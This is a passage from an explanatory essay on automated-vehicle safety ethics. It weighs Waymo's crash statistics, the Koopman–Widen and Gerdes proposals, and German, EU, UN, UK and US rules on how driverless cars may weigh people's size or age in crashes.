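It does weaken one of Waymo's claims. The company says that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries, because its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than expected from the benchmark and each such crash hurts at least one person. But some of the benchmark injuries would have been to drivers of cars whose Waymo equivalents were empty. The figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many injury crashes were avoided, but not of how many people were spared injury.

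There is much less evidence about deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so they would have had about six over Waymo's distance. A fleet that was no safer would have one or none less than 2 per cent of the time, so a count that low would be good evidence of improvement. Two would fall just short of the usual 5 per cent threshold, because the same fleet would have two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately and says it hasn't driven enough to show a significant difference. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, against 58 expected.

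In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman called it disingenuous of Waymo to suggest that it was already saving lives. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, and he estimated that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average US driver. Waymo's growth has since made that estimate out of date, but the claim that it saves lives is still extrapolated from injuries.

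The published crash totals aren't broken down by pedestrians' age, disability or clothing, so they provide almost no evidence about particular groups. Suppose 5 of the 93 expected pedestrian crashes would have injured children, and 5 of Waymo's 7 actual pedestrian crashes did. The cars would then have cut pedestrian crashes by 92 per cent without making children any safer. The differences in detection described earlier could therefore persist even when the average is very good.

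### Limits besides the average

Koopman and Widen consider a positive risk balance necessary but insufficient. They imagine a fleet of cars that halves road deaths but kills only children getting on or off school buses. A second imagined fleet cuts pedestrian deaths by 90 per cent, but every remaining death is caused by a car that rolled through a stop sign. The public would probably reject both fleets even though they would save many lives.

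Koopman and Widen therefore want several limits to apply at once. A car shouldn't transfer risk to vulnerable groups. Its software should almost never drive in a way that would be negligent for a human driver, and the manufacturer should be held responsible when it does. Developers should also fix any recurring pattern of harm that a reasonable design change could prevent. Other criteria cover industry standards, regulation and fairness, including whether a company may use its safety drivers to avoid blame.

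Koopman and Widen argue that courts judge negligence by the particular act. Forty years of safe driving don't excuse someone who runs a red light while drunk, so halving deaths shouldn't excuse a fleet either. But avoiding blame isn't enough. In an example based on a 2022 robotaxi crash, an automated car turns across the path of a speeding car, detects its mistake and stops in the way. The other driver may bear most of the blame, yet a more defensive driver would have waited before turning. Koopman and Widen want companies to do better than human drivers both on crashes their cars cause and on all crashes.

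Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses illegally in Austin, which shows why a separate limit on recurring failures is useful. A car can do this hundreds of times without hitting a child, and its injury statistics won't reflect the danger until a child is hurt.

The proposal's main weakness is that it doesn't rank the limits. Braking more readily for a possible child may protect one vulnerable group while endangering another, such as motorcyclists. Engineers also can't test whether the amount of negligent driving is "vanishingly small" unless that limit is given as a number.

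Delay can also cause harm. Waymo cites RAND's modelling, which found that releasing slightly safer cars early could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. Koopman and Widen object to making present road users bear extra risk for the sake of future ones. Their objection is strong when the cars are still less safe than human drivers, but it weakens once the cars injure fewer people overall, because keeping them off the road then means more injuries among present road users. A developer could often respect the limits without withdrawing the fleet, for example by keeping its cars away from school bus routes until it has fixed the fault.

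### The duties drivers already have

Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford, worked with Ford on a proposal based on existing law. He explains in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that drivers owe a duty of care to everyone on the road, which they meet by obeying traffic law except where they have to break a rule to avoid a collision. A car may therefore cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist if nothing is coming the other way, but it may not speed just because everyone else does.

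If another person creates a conflict, such as by running a red light, the automated car must still do all it physically can to avoid a crash with that person, but it must not bring anyone else into the conflict. If a cyclist swerves in front of it, the car brakes as hard as it can and steers into any free space, but not into an oncoming car, whatever the likely injuries. Gerdes thinks no system could reliably calculate those injuries.

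This rules out most uses of mass and size in choosing between victims. In Lin's case of the SUV and the hatchback, the software would check who was already part of the conflict instead of comparing the vehicles' weights. Koopman and Widen suggest a similar interim rule, under which a car about to hit somebody may try to reduce the harm but may not endanger anyone who was safe until then. The car couldn't swerve away from a tree into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers.

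The rule works less well when nobody is at fault. Gerdes mentions that falling trees, sinkholes and mechanical failures can also cause collisions, and then there is no wrongdoer with whom to settle the conflict. A four-year-old who runs into the road is hardly a wrongdoer either, but Gerdes's proposal treats her better than the responsibility principle in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner does, because her mistake doesn't reduce the effort the car must make to protect her.

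A duty of care also does not settle how to divide small risks in traffic. The car in the earlier example, which edges away from lorries and towards hatchbacks, may be careful on each trip and still shift risk towards hatchbacks over many trips. Detecting that shift requires statistics about outcomes.

Participants in a November 2019 workshop held by a UK government unit and a University of York programme also favoured looking at outcomes. They considered whether cars should detect characteristics that discrimination law protects, such as age or disability, and use them to keep people safe. According to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Autonomous vehicles and safety*, they concluded that the technology wasn't good enough. They preferred accurate prediction of people's paths, general safety measures, and specifying what the car should achieve, such as giving every pedestrian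 time to get out of the road after crossing.

That example shows how a car can protect a slow walker without labelling her old or disabled, because it only needs to detect that she is still in the road. But a developer who never records age or disability in tests can't tell whether the car gives everyone enough time. It is sensible to keep age and disability out of the car's choices between people and use them, with consent, when checking the results.

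The workshop said that cars should make everyone safer and shouldn't aim for better outcomes for particular people. The European Commission report goes further and suggests that cars should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk. Suppose wheelchair users face twice the risk of other pedestrians, and automated cars halve the risk for both groups. That would meet the workshop's standard, but it would fall short of what the report suggests because wheelchair users would still face twice the risk of other pedestrians.

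### What the law requires

One of the German ethics commission's advisory rules forbids distinctions by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in accidents that the car can't avoid. Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues (2021) describe this more broadly in *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles*, saying that the commission condemned any classification by personal features such as age and gender.

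Germany put part of this into its Road Traffic Act in 2021, for cars that operate without a driver in approved areas. Such a car must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain a similar ban and also forbid the car to rank the lives of people outside it below those of its occupants. Their suggested guideline is no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation, or one per 300 million kilometres at an average of 30 km/h. The rules at first allowed only small series of up to 1,500 cars of each type per year, but in 2025 the Commission announced plans to relax this limit.

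UN Regulation 157 limits when Level 3 cars may swerve and uses a competent and careful human driver as its standard for avoiding crashes. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which would require a safety case and monitoring on the road. They scheduled a vote on it for June 2026.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. These must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The first aim is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes drunk and distracted people. The Law Commission had recommended against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups, but neither aim mentions such shifts. The government gathered evidence for the principles in 2025 and planned to have the full system working in the second half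 of 2027.

As of early 2026, the United States had no national law specifically for driverless cars, although Congress had debated one since 2017. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen point out that, in practice, the agency acts on specific dangerous behaviours and not on a fleet's overall crash rate. The Waymo and Zoox recalls fit this pattern. Since June 2025, NHTSA has required fewer reports of minor crashes, and operators still don't have to report their mileage. In 2025, the transport department announced plans to revise standards that assume a human driver.

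None of these rules clearly forbids the result in the table of 100 injuries, where more pedestrians are injured but fewer people in every other group are. The German and EU bans apply to a choice between lives in an emergency, while here the risk shifts to pedestrians over many ordinary trips. A British regulator might object that careful drivers wouldn't injure 15 pedestrians, and a US regulator could recall the software if it found that a specific defect caused the increase.

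### Size and the ban on weighing age

A car that sorts objects by size will often separate children from adults, even if it has no category for age. Whether this breaks the German or EU ban depends on how the car uses the distinction.

Slowing down near a short pedestrian is acceptable because it does not trade one life against another. German law requires drivers to take special care around children, older people and those who need help, by reducing speed and being ready to brake. A car designed to ignore whether someone might be a child would have difficulty meeting this duty unless it took the same care around everyone.

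Using size in an unavoidable crash is harder to defend. Suppose a car must hit one of two pedestrians at the same speed, and its harm model gives a 50 per cent chance of serious injury for a person one metre tall and 40 per cent for a taller one. A planner that minimises harm steers towards the taller person. The developer could argue that the software compares only injuries and gives no weight to age. But it uses a feature of the person's body to decide who gets hit, and the person it spares is usually short because she is a child. The German commission's reference to physical constitution suggests that it wanted to prevent something close to this, even though the software never estimates age.

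The safer reading for a developer is that the car may use a person's size to recognise her and predict her path, but not to decide how much her injury counts relative to another pedestrian's. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner comes close to this because it uses one harm formula for all pedestrians and cyclists. Weighting people by age group, as Evans and colleagues suggest, would probably be unlawful in Germany.

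A developer can test for compliance by swapping the two pedestrians in a simulated crash and changing nothing else. If the car then changes direction to follow the taller one, size is influencing whom it hits. The test should use the detector's real output as well as perfect labels, because a planner with equal weights can still favour adults if the detector misses the child.
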